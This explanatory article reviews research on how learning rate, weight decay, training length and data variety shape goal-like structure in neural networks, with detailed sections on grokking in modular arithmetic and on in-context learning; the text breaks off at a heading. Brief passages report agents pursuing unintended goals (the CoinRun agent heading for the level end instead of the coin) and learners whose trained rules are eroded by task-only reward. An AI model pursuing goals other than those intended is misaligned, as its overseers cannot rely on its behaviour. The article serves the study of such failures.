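# How the intensity of training pressure shapes whether goal-directed structure forms in neural networks

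## What training pressure is and what counts as goal-like structure

Training adjusts a neural network's millions or billions of internal numbers until the network does well at some task. Some trained networks behave as if they had a goal, steering towards the same outcome from many starting points, including situations that never came up in training. That outcome may differ from the one their designers intended. Researchers in AI safety therefore ask which features of training make goal-like behaviour appear, which goal it serves and how long it lasts. One candidate is the intensity of training, meaning how strongly training pushes on the network, how long it continues and how varied its examples are.

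### How training changes a network

The adjustable numbers inside a network are its weights. They determine how it turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output. Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. For every weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The list of all these rates is the gradient, and one training step moves the weights a short distance against it:

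new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The factor η is the learning rate. If η is small, the network needs many steps to improve much, but if it is very large, each step can overshoot a good solution and the loss may rise.

Most training recipes add weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, write the combined step as

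new weights = (1 − ηλ) × old weights − η × U

where λ sets the strength of the decay and U is the direction that the training algorithm works out from the gradient. A weight that does nothing to lower the loss has no gradient holding it up, so it fades. On the traditional view, which *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) restates, this pull reduces overfitting and favours simpler models.

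Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can supply the correct output at each moment. The network controls an agent, such as a character in a maze, and a reward signal scores what happens. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents this approach as an alternative to designing controllers by hand. The network's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later rewards weighted less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets this weighting. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

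In REINFORCE, a basic algorithm of this kind, the agent plays through an episode and the weights then change as follows, in the version that the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out:

new weights = old weights + η × Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

Here π(aₖ | sₖ) is the probability the policy gave to the action taken at step k, Gₖ is the discounted return from that step on, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. The update makes actions more likely if they led to a positive return and less likely if they led to a negative one.

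### Four settings, not one quantity

Training pressure refers to a family of settings. Experimenters mostly vary four: the learning rate, the size of the rewards, the length of training and the variety of the data. In some cases these have nearly the same effect, but not in general, so it isn't enough to describe training pressure as higher or lower.

Reward size can change what a network learns without changing the goal that the rewards specify. In the REINFORCE formula, doubling every reward doubles every Gₖ and therefore the step, exactly as if the learning rate had doubled. This equivalence fails in algorithms that rescale the gradient by its recent size, which cancels a constant factor, and in those that add a bonus for random exploration, which shrinks relative to the rewards as they grow. Doubling the rewards does not change the goal, however. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel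 and Ho, 2026) cites a classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern in decision theory: two utility functions that differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant express the same preferences.

The effects of learning rate and weight decay are also hard to separate. Liu and colleagues trained language models of 100 million to a billion weights and matched runs only on the ratio of learning rate to the overall size of the weights. Across 26 comparisons, the matched runs had almost the same loss throughout training, despite quite different learning rate schedules. The average gaps were below 0.005, while changing only the random seed in one standard configuration produced gaps of 0.011 to 0.016. But two networks with equal loss can contain different mechanisms. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), runs with the same product of learning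 rate and weight decay behaved differently depending on how the product was split, so the product alone can't substitute for both settings.

Length of training is the number of steps, and many small steps do not in general produce the same result as a few large ones. Data variety determines which gradients the network receives, and hence which shortcuts keep working, but it is not a multiplier in the update formula. Training a maze agent ten times longer on one maze gives it more of the same kind of update, while training it on ten times as many mazes changes the updates themselves. An experiment that varies one of these settings is weak evidence about the others.

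### A ladder of evidence

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it warms and switches off the heating at, say, 20 degrees. The mechanism is stable, and its switching fits a single ranking of outcomes in which temperatures closer to 20 rank higher. But nothing in it represents a warm room or the steps that lead to one, so a candle held under the strip would keep the heating off even as the room froze. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) note in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* that people speak of a thermostat as trying to keep a room warm whether or not it has internal states that reflect such an aim. Evidence for goal-like structure in neural networks comes in similar grades, from a stable mechanism, to behavior that fits a single ranking of outcomes, to internal representations of an outcome and the steps that lead to it, and evidence for a weaker grade does not imply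 a stronger one.

The lowest level is a stable circuit, a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. Small networks that learn arithmetic can form one, sometimes after a long delay that researchers call grokking. A circuit that adds numbers does not steer towards any outcome, so finding one is little evidence that the network has goals.

At the next level, a system is coherent, meaning that its choices fit one consistent ranking. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured coherence in agents that had learned to reach coloured shapes in mazes. They put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. An agent is coherent in their sense if each object can be given a score such that the probability of choosing A over B is σ(score A − score B), where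 σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

The held-out pairs matter because they show that Brown and Young's scores predict something new, unlike a utility function made up afterwards to fit the behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses the observation, pressed by Rohin Shah among others, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature twitching on the ground maximises the function that awards 1 for exactly those twitches and 0 for anything else. Grace argues that coherence also depends on what is inside the system. Two parked cars look alike from the street, but if the couple in one is content to sit there and the couple in the other cannot agree on where to drive, the second car will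 probably move in the end.

The next level of goal-like structure is an internal plan that causes action. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They read the plans using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recover a concept from a network's internal activity. They then added to that activity the pattern for "never step here" along a short route and a pattern pointing into a longer one. The agent took the longer route in 90 to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they altered. When they added random patterns of similar size instead, it did so about 30% of the time.

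Decoding a plan from a network without such an intervention is weaker evidence than it looks. For a network of the same type, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that most probes predicted well, but only the one for the future directions of boxes had a strong causal effect.

A trained agent can also do well at a complicated task without reaching this rung. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a network with five million weights that learned to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game of survival and toolmaking, over a billion steps. Probes of the network accurately predicted the agent's next achievement or item, but so did probes given only the contents of the game screen. Steering the agent with the probes failed. The investigator concluded that the agent had reflexes tied to particular goals and no long-range reasoning that could be redirected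 to a new goal. Psychologists use a comparable test to distinguish habits from goals in animals. As Abel and Ho describe it, the experimenter moves the water in a maze and checks whether the rat soon stops going to the old place.

The last kind of evidence is whether a disposition survives further training. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), simulated learners acquired rules of conduct from human feedback and then trained in a sandbox that rewarded only finishing the task. At a learning rate of 0.05, 500 rounds of sandbox training raised the probability of a violation from below 0.007 to 0.999. Learners that kept replaying the earlier material stayed at or below 0.0001. So a disposition that looks complete at the end of one stage may not survive the next. Survival does not by itself indicate a goal, because a reflex can survive too. It is informative only once another test has identified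 what survived.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

The Craftax agent raises the question of what a goal inside a network would look like. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Carlsmith describes a cleanly goal-directed system as having a goal slot and a separate goal-pursuing engine, which consists of its knowledge of the world and its ability to reason about means. If the goal in the slot changes, the same engine pursues the new goal. In a messy system, the apparent pursuit of a goal arises from a tangle of local rules, impulses and tastes, with no clear boundary between goal and skill. Carlsmith treats brittleness as a matter of degree and suspects that humans fall somewhere in the middle.

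Sen Sharma and colleagues found something close to a slot for the current goal in a language model that writes code. The prompt listed several sub-tasks, and a set of 250 attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier text, retrieved the next sub-task from the list. When the researchers replaced the states those heads read with the corresponding states from a different prompt, the model wrote code for the other prompt's sub-task about 94% of the time, even in another programming language. Because the goal came from the prompt, the result demonstrates machinery for pursuing whatever goal the text supplies, rather than a goal that training has built in. The model also appears to recompute its current sub-goal repeatedly, and Sen Sharma and colleagues accept that on some philosophical accounts a goal must be one continuously held state.

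The Craftax agent is at the messy end. Its investigator could redirect it by replacing between 500 and 50,000 of its weights with those from a copy retrained on a new reward, but each target needed its own set of weights. Carlsmith notes that if goals and skills mix like this, training may have to rework habits and patterns of attention across the network to change a goal, rather than make a small adjustment.

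Carlsmith also thinks that having to adapt across many environments favours explicit reasoning about means, while having to be fast and efficient in a narrow range favours local rules. For example, a bond trader with well-trained instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, but not after both move to a market where those instincts are wrong. The argument rests on plausibility, not experiment, but it gives a reason to expect that more varied data and longer training on narrow data could have opposite effects on whether such reasoning forms.

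### Whether a goal lies in the system or in the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness is an objective property that can be measured. When a mouse heads for the cheese in a maze, its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and ordinary observation can't show which. Different mechanisms could produce the same pursuit, so there need not be a single internal signature. Part of the goal may also lie outside the animal. For example, a mouse may search only for something yellow when the yellow thing is in fact cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well an observer's model fits a system, and that goals need not be internal properties of agents.

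They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because the networks sorted points into classes, which involves no steering towards an outcome, and the weights of many separately trained networks are harder to interpret than the activity of a single running network.

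Intervention answers the objection better than probing does. When Bush and colleagues altered the state they had read as a plan, the agent took the route that the altered plan implied, which an observer's choice of description could not cause. But interventions do not always work this well. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues decoded rough maps of a grid world from a language model, yet altering a single layer at the positions they tried did not change what the model did. Only changes across all layers at once had an effect. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of an agent's internal state had a correlation of 0.77 with how settled its next action was, but transplanting that state from one run to another did not reliably steer the action. These failures may be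 due to crude tools. Even a perfect intervention would not solve the mouse problem, because control over the route does not reveal whether the goal is cheese or food.

The objection matters less for research on training settings than it seems to, because an experimenter who applies one fixed test to networks trained at different learning rates holds the observer constant. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the networks, whatever the test measures. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful, as long as researchers keep the assumptions behind them in mind.

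### The band hypothesis and its rivals

Suppose an agent trains in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner. The first question is whether goal-like structure forms, meaning that the agent learns to navigate rather than only repeat a string of turns. If it does navigate, it may be heading for the cheese or for the corner, and its behavior in the training mazes would look the same either way. In the best-known case, an agent in the video game CoinRun ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Later training with a different target may or may not erase what the agent learned. A single training setting can have different effects on whether a goal forms, what the goal is, and whether it survives later training. For example, moving the cheese around makes heading for the corner a losing policy, but we can't infer from this how well a goal of reaching the cheese would survive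 later training.

The band hypothesis holds that goal-like structure is most likely to form under moderate training pressure. The intuition is that weak pressure leaves a network with memorised answers or loose habits, while very strong pressure drives it into narrow shortcuts or keeps overwriting whatever structure has formed. The hypothesis is testable only if it concerns one setting at a time. It then predicts that, as that setting increases and everything else stays fixed, the share of training runs in which the structure passes a stated test rises and then falls.

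If ten networks are trained at each of three increasing learning rates and the structure appears in one, eight and two of them, the result supports the band hypothesis. Counts of one, eight and eight suggest a threshold beyond which more pressure makes no difference to how often the structure forms. Counts of one, four and eight suggest a steady rise, though a fourth, higher rate might still reveal a fall. Carlsmith's argument about varied environments, taken alone, predicts that the structure will form steadily more often as the data becomes more varied. An experiment with only two values of a setting cannot distinguish these patterns, and one with a single run at each value cannot estimate how likely the structure is to form.

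A fourth possibility is that structure appears and later vanishes during training. This is a band when the setting is training length, visible across the saved copies of one run, but it can produce a false band when the setting is the learning rate. Suppose every network passes through a goal-like phase, and a higher learning rate makes that phase come earlier. An experimenter who looks only at step 10,000 will find no structure at low rates, where the phase hasn't started, plenty at middle rates, and none at high rates, where it has already ended. Checking several points in each run would show that the phase occurs at every rate.

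Some declines in goal-like structure are also trivial, because a network that has learned nothing has no goals. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* reports that training became unstable at the highest learning rates, and *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* reports that excessive weight decay made models fail. Failures like these would reduce any ability one tested. The band hypothesis is interesting only if goal-like structure becomes rarer while the networks still do well at their training task.

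## Modular arithmetic: learning rate, weight decay and the switch from memorising to a general rule

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is one full round plus 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. Suppose a network trains on 30% of them, about 3,800, including 100 + 50 but not 90 + 60. If it has only memorised its examples, it will get the first sum right but can get the second right only by chance. If it has learned the rule, it will get both right. Researchers can therefore use accuracy on the sums left out of training, called test accuracy, to tell the two solutions apart and check how each training setting affects which one forms.

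Small networks trained on modular arithmetic often memorise the training examples first and learn a general rule later. Training accuracy soon reaches 100% while test accuracy stays low. Thousands of steps later, with no change in the data or the settings, test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this pattern, called grokking, in 2022.

### The circuit behind the jump

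Research from 2022 and 2023 established what such a network learns. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, on 30% of the sums modulo 113. They used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, and test accuracy rose after about 10,000 steps. They worked out the network's algorithm from its weights.

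The network places the numbers around a circle. It turns a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. The whole number k, the frequency, is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 wraps around the circle. The middle of the network then combines the two inputs with a school identity,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its counterpart for sines, which amounts to adding one rotation to the other. A full turn changes nothing, so the step of subtracting 113 takes care of itself. Finally, for every candidate answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

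With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed added the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them.

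Their interventions support this reading. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten middle-layer directions that carry the sines and cosines of these frequencies, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

Because they knew the circuit, they could also track its growth. In one test, they removed the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training sums, which rises once the network relies on the circuit. Until about step 1,400, the network only memorised. The circuit then grew until step 9,400, although the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The test loss fell between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Someone who looked only at the network's answers would have dated the circuit thousands of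 steps too late. Dating a goal by the first behaviour that reveals it could lead to the same error.

With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to grok, and without weight decay or some other penalty on complicated solutions, they did not grok at all. The best-known explanation is the circuit-efficiency account that Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023. A memorised list and the trigonometric circuit can both produce the right answers on the training sums, but the circuit does so with smaller weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it slowly moves the network from the list to the circuit.

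This account has led to successful predictions, which the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. Varma and colleagues predicted and then found "ungrokking", in which a network that has already learned the general rule trains further on a smaller part of the table and loses the rule. Memorising becomes more efficient when there are fewer entries, and below a critical number it is more efficient than the rule. They also found "semi-grokking", a delayed rise to only partial test accuracy. Ungrokking matters more for persistence, because a fully formed circuit that worked perfectly lasted only while the training data kept it more efficient than memorising.

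### Four outcomes and a Goldilocks zone

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) examines how learning rate and weight decay determine whether a network memorises a list of answers or learns the general rule. The study used a toy network with two parts. The representation holds one adjustable number for each symbol, and the decoder must produce the answer from the sum of two of these numbers. The main task was ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, with 45 of the 55 distinct pairs used for training and 10 for validation.

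One set of runs varied the learning rates of both the representation and the decoder. Others fixed the representation's learning rate at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.01 and its weight decay from 0 to 10 or 20, depending on the loss. The runs were sorted by when accuracy passed 90%.

| Outcome | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
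|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| Confusion | No | No | Does not apply |

In this toy network, the general rule is to space the representations of numbers evenly. If the values representing 0 to 9 are evenly spaced, 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 give the decoder the same input, so a decoder that has learned the answer to 6 + 8 also gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it. Training produces this spacing because it pulls together the decoder inputs for sums with the same answer, such as 6 + 8 and 7 + 7, which must both lead to 14.

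A fast decoder removes that pull. It learns the right answer to each sum from the numbers' random positions, so the training loss falls to almost nothing, little gradient remains to make the representation orderly, and the network memorises. To avoid this, the representation has to learn faster than the decoder. If it learns much faster, it becomes orderly early, but the decoder takes so long to learn to use it that generalisation comes late. Liu and colleagues got quick generalisation only when the representation learned moderately faster.

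The outcome beyond the edges depends on which settings they varied. When they varied the two learning rates, a decoder that learned too fast memorised the training sums, but one that learned too slowly still generalised in the end. When they varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, a fast decoder memorised with little decay, and with heavy decay it ended in confusion, too simple to fit even the training sums. The "Goldilocks zone", which contains comprehension and grokking, lay between memorisation and confusion. They found a similar layout for a transformer adding modulo 53 and for a network that recognises handwritten digits.

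This is the clearest published example of a band in a training setting, but it supports only a weak form of the band hypothesis. Above the upper edge in weight decay, the networks fail at their training task, so it is trivial that they don't learn the general rule. The lower edge is more interesting because networks below it succeed in training by memorising, although "memorisation" here means only that the rule had not appeared by step 100,000.

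### The weight decay boundary in 2026

Two large sweeps have since mapped these boundaries in more detail. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97 in 384 configurations. The configurations combined three network widths, four training fractions between 30 and 97%, four learning rates between 0.001 and 0.03, and four weight decays between 0.1 and 3. Twenty-eight runs diverged at high learning rates and low weight decay. Of the remaining 356, 297 passed 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. When weight decay was 1 or more, nearly all of the remaining runs reached this accuracy, whatever the learning rate. When it was 0.1, fewer than 60% did, and success depended on the learning rate.

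Kataria describes the boundary as sharp and conjectures that below it the memorised solution is stable, so longer training would not produce generalisation. The data are too coarse to establish either point, because neighbouring values of weight decay differ by a factor of about three and most configurations had a single seed. Networks still generalised at the highest weight decay tested, so the sweep alone shows a threshold. Showing a band would require generalisation to fall at some higher value.

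Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, did find that fall. They trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decays, for 24,000 steps each. With weak decay the networks memorised, and with moderate decay they generalised. With stronger decay some networks passed 90% training accuracy and later dropped below it. One of these peaked at 95% and finished at 20%. Other networks never fitted the training sums, either because the decay was too strong or because a very high learning rate made training unstable. A second grid of 1,890 small transformers showed broadly the same pattern. All the networks in a grid started from the same seed, so the results show which settings led to each outcome but not how likely each outcome is.

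The upper edge lay near a weight decay of 0.0008, far below the values at which Kataria's networks did best. The experiments used different training algorithms and scaled the loss differently, so the two figures are not comparable, and a weight decay that is moderate in one experiment may be extreme in another.

### Why too little and too much decay both fail

Pracher and colleagues also offer a theory of the edges. Under weight decay a network's outputs settle slightly short of their targets, even when every training answer is already correct. Consider one trigonometric pattern in the table of sums, and let Λ be the strength with which the network responds to training along that pattern. The network then expresses only the fraction Λ/(Λ + 2λ) of the pattern, where λ is the weight decay after an adjustment for the scale of the loss. The shortfall is greatest for patterns the network represents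 weakly. This leftover error makes Λ grow, while weight decay shrinks it:

rate of change of Λ = 2λ × (q/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ)

Here q is larger when more of the target lies in the pattern and when errors build it up more effectively. Growth stops at

Λ* = √(λ² + q) − λ

Increasing weight decay therefore speeds everything up, through the factor 2λ, but lowers the ceiling Λ*. Take q = 1 and suppose the network needs Λ = 0.6 to answer hidden sums correctly. At λ = 0.1 the ceiling is about 0.90, so the network reaches 0.6, though slowly. At λ = 1 the ceiling is 0.41, so it never reaches 0.6. With very weak decay the pattern would eventually become strong enough, but training ends first.

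If this is right, the lower edge depends largely on how long the networks are trained, and longer training would move it but not the upper edge. It also suggests that little of the upper edge supports the band hypothesis. In the curves fitted to the larger grid, the rule becomes unreachable at a weight decay of 0.00070, and networks fail to fit the training sums at about 0.00084. Only in the narrow range between these values would a network do well in training and still lack the rule because of too much decay.

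The theory has some experimental support beyond the shape of the map. Pracher and colleagues trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97. For only the first 3,000 steps, they pushed one network in each pair towards the internal organisation of an already trained network. The pushed networks reached 50% test accuracy at step 13,528 on average, compared with 20,200 for the other networks. However, they inferred the constants behind the fitted curves from the map and did not measure them inside the networks. The theory also follows only one pattern, while real networks use several.

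Another explanation is based on the overall size of the weights. In 2023 Liu, Michaud and Tegmark showed that they could induce or eliminate grokking by changing the initial size of the weights. They propose that the network generalises once its weights have shrunk enough for it to reach a general solution. Kataria's measurements fit this explanation. In all 14 tracked runs with a noticeable delay, the weights were smaller at generalisation than at memorisation, with a median ratio of 0.42.

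Shrinking weights do not explain every case of delayed generalisation. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a network on handwritten digits without weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew. The efficiency account does not explain this result either, because it depends on weight decay.

### Learning rate mostly sets the delay

Learning rate has much less influence on whether the rule forms. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on six operations modulo 97, using a weight decay of 1, six learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01 and three seeds for each combination, for a total of 108 runs. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b² grokked at every learning rate, while a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab did not grok at any. The average delay fell from about 136,000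 steps at the lowest rate to about 200 at the highest. Across this more than 300-fold range, learning rate changed when an operation grokked but not whether it did. If Xu had stopped every run at step 10,000, the slowest networks would have been classed as memorisers.

The delay depends on learning rate and weight decay together. Each update multiplies an unused weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is again the plain weight decay, so the weight shrinks to about a third of its size in 1/(ηλ) steps. In Xu's standard runs this shrinking time is 1,000 steps, and addition grokked after about 2,900. Xu also ran a slow version with one more layer, a learning rate of 0.00005 and a weight decay of 0.1. Its shrinking time is 200,000 steps, and addition grokked after about 570,000. In both cases the delay was just under three shrinking times.

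Pracher and colleagues found the same proportionality across their grids. But they note that simple linear models, which learn no new features, also show it, so the timing alone cannot confirm their theory. The relation was weaker in Kataria's networks, where quadrupling the learning rate only halved the time to generalise. The product of learning rate and weight decay therefore gives a useful first estimate of the delay, but not an exact one.

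The slow runs also weaken Kataria's conjecture, because they generalised at a weight decay of 0.1. Lack of time probably doesn't explain all of Kataria's failures, though, because the limit of 150,000 steps allows 15 shrinking times at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. The boundary's position seems to depend on the network and the data as well as on weight decay.

The learning rate also changes how the network reaches the general rule. Xu measured how much the outcome of two successive updates depends on their order, which indicates how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Before the network generalised, this measure rose to about 10,000 at low learning rates but only to between 20 and 60 at high ones. At the lowest rate, it began to rise with 95% of the wait for generalisation still to come. Pushing the weights in the directions this measure identifies did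 not speed up grokking in any of 27 runs, so a sharply curved loss seems to accompany the switch to the general rule without causing it.

### How much the data decide

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, argue that the focus on learning rate and weight decay is misplaced. On their account, grokking can happen only if two regions overlap without coinciding: the combinations of weights that do well on the training sums, and those that do well on the hidden sums. These regions depend on the data and the design of the network, and learning rate and weight decay affect only the path that training takes through them.

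Tian and colleagues' main evidence comes from changing how they split sums and their mirror images, such as 20 + 30 and 30 + 20, between the training and test sets. When the training set is a random half of the sums modulo 97, many test sums have their mirror image in it, and about three quarters of the pairs appear there in at least one order. They kept both orders on the same side of the split, which reduced this share to half. They changed nothing else, and test accuracy stayed low across ten seeds. As they put the two orders of more pairs on opposite sides, grokking gradually returned.

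The number of training examples can therefore be a poor guide to how much information they contain. Such a split does not necessarily rule out the general rule, however. In their paired experiment, Pracher and colleagues also presented each pair of numbers in one order only and hid half of the pairs, yet the networks generalised after a delay. Their design and training algorithm were different, so the amount of data a network needs depends on both.

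Tian and colleagues also mapped the effects of learning rate and weight decay for a harder operation, x to the power y modulo 1997, as they increased the range of x and y from 97 values to 1,997. The region of memorisation shrank and was finally replaced by one of quick generalisation, so the lower edge of the Goldilocks zone can vanish once the data are rich enough. Confusion also became common at the larger ranges. Kataria similarly found that training on a larger share of the table partly made up for weaker decay. Doubling the training fraction cut the time to generalise by a factor of about four, while doubling the network's width cut it by a factor of only 1.2.

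### Collapse after very long training

Most experiments stop soon after test accuracy rises. Prakash and Martin trained for much longer, first in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) and then in their 2026 study. Their digit network, trained on 1,000 images without weight decay, reached its peak test accuracy at around one million steps. By ten million steps, test accuracy had fallen to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. Guessing among ten digits would give only 10%, although they describe the drop as a return to chance. A transformer trained on modular addition also eventually lost its test accuracy.

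The collapse differs from ungrokking because the training data stayed the same, and the efficiency account does not predict it without weight decay. Prakash and Martin link the collapse to abnormally large components that appear in the weight matrices at about the same time. In the digit network, some of these components resembled particular digits, as if the network had begun to match new images to a few stored examples. A weight decay of 0.01 reduced the number of these components and the loss of accuracy.

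This is a stronger case for the band hypothesis than the upper edge in weight decay, because an ability appears and then disappears as training continues, while the network performs its training task perfectly throughout. But Prakash and Martin measured only test accuracy and the statistics of the weights, and did not check whether the trigonometric circuit had broken down or something else had begun to override it.

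### Whether grokking is a phase transition

Researchers often call the jump a phase transition, a term borrowed from physics, where it describes changes such as water freezing. In physics, a phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows and would be abrupt in an infinitely large system. A change that stays smooth however large the system becomes is called a crossover, even if it is steep.

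Nanda and colleagues gave reason to doubt the stronger description, since the circuit they studied grew gradually while test loss stayed flat. A smooth process inside the network can still produce a sudden rise in accuracy. The network gets a sum right only once the correct answer scores higher than every other candidate, and as Pracher and colleagues point out, many of the sums held out of training may reach that point at nearly the same time.

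Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the physical claim in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They treated the modulus as the size of the system, varied it along with the training fraction, and trained 50 seeds for each combination. They then measured how concentrated each network's internal activity was in a few directions. As the modulus grew, the change from diffuse to concentrated activity became steeper and stayed near a training fraction of 0.4. The variation between seeds near that point also grew with the modulus, whereas in a crossover it should level off. On a standard score for comparing fits, a fit with continued growth did better than one with levelling off by 11.4 points in the first set of runs and by 16.8 in a second set with larger moduli.

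That is good evidence against the simple kind of crossover they considered, but it does not show whether the transition is continuous or a jump between two distinct states. One statistic suggested a jump at the largest moduli, but the seeds did not fall into two separate groups, as we would expect from a jump. Rival theories describe grokking as a continuous transition, a jump, or a slow relaxation like that of glass, and these data do not distinguish between them.

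The test is also about the amount of data. It therefore does not conflict with the circuit's gradual growth over time, and it does not establish that the boundary in weight decay is a phase transition. One way to check whether the change at that boundary is abrupt would be to raise weight decay, lower it again, and see whether the network returns by the same route. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) predicts that the network would not return by the same route for the late collapse, but does not test this.

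### A rule without a goal

The trigonometric circuit is a stable mechanism without a goal. The network receives two numbers and returns one, and its answer does not affect the next input, so it has nothing to steer towards. Reinforcement learning on language models can also produce a long plateau in performance and then a jump, but the shape of that curve cannot show whether the network has acquired a skill or a goal.

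## In-context learning: how task variety and training time decide which solution a transformer keeps

A chatbot that reads "dog, chien; cat, chat; horse" can continue with "cheval", because the earlier pairs show that the task is to translate into French. This ability is called in-context learning, and the network's weights do not change while it happens. The network can recognise a task from training and recall what it stored, or it can apply a method that also works for tasks it has never met. Which of these it ends up doing depends largely on how many different tasks it trained on and for how long. In some experiments the general method appears first and memorised tasks later replace it, which is the reverse of grokking.

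### Two solutions to the same prompt

Much of this research uses tasks so simple that both solutions can be written as formulas. Each task is defined by a list of eight numbers, t. An input x is also a list of eight numbers, and the output y is the sum of the products of matching entries in x and t, plus a little random noise. A prompt contains up to 16 pairs of x and y from the same task, and a transformer has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. Every training prompt has new inputs and new noise, but its task comes from a fixed pool of M tasks, so experimenters can vary M without changing the number of prompts.

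The memorising solution compares the prompt with every task in the pool. Let Eₘ be the sum of the squared errors that task tₘ would make on the pairs so far, and v the variance of the noise. The solution then estimates the task as a weighted average:

estimate = Σₘ pₘtₘ, with pₘ proportional to exp(−Eₘ/2v)

Tasks that fit the prompt well get far more weight than the others. The general solution is ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a line to data. It ignores the pool and computes

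estimate = (XᵀX + vI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X is the table of example inputs, y is the list of their outputs and I is the identity matrix. Without the term vI this would be the ordinary best fit. The extra term pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, so that noise has less influence on it.

Suppose each task is a single number, the slope of a line, and the pool contains the slopes 1 and 4. The noise variance is 0.25, and a prompt from a new task with slope 2 gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). Ridge regression estimates a slope of 10/5.25, or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7 at x = 3, close to the true value of 6. The memorising solution puts nearly all its weight on slope 1, which fits the pairs better than slope 4, and predicts 3. But the memorising solution is more accurate when the prompt comes from a task in the pool. After the single noisy pair (1, 1.4) from the task with slope 1, it estimates a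 slope of 1.00, while ridge regression estimates 1.12.

For any finite pool of training tasks, the memorising solution has the lowest average loss that training can reach, so a network that behaves like ridge regression has not fully minimised its training loss. The difference in loss between the two solutions shrinks as the pool grows, because a dense enough pool contains a close match for almost any task.

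### The task-diversity threshold

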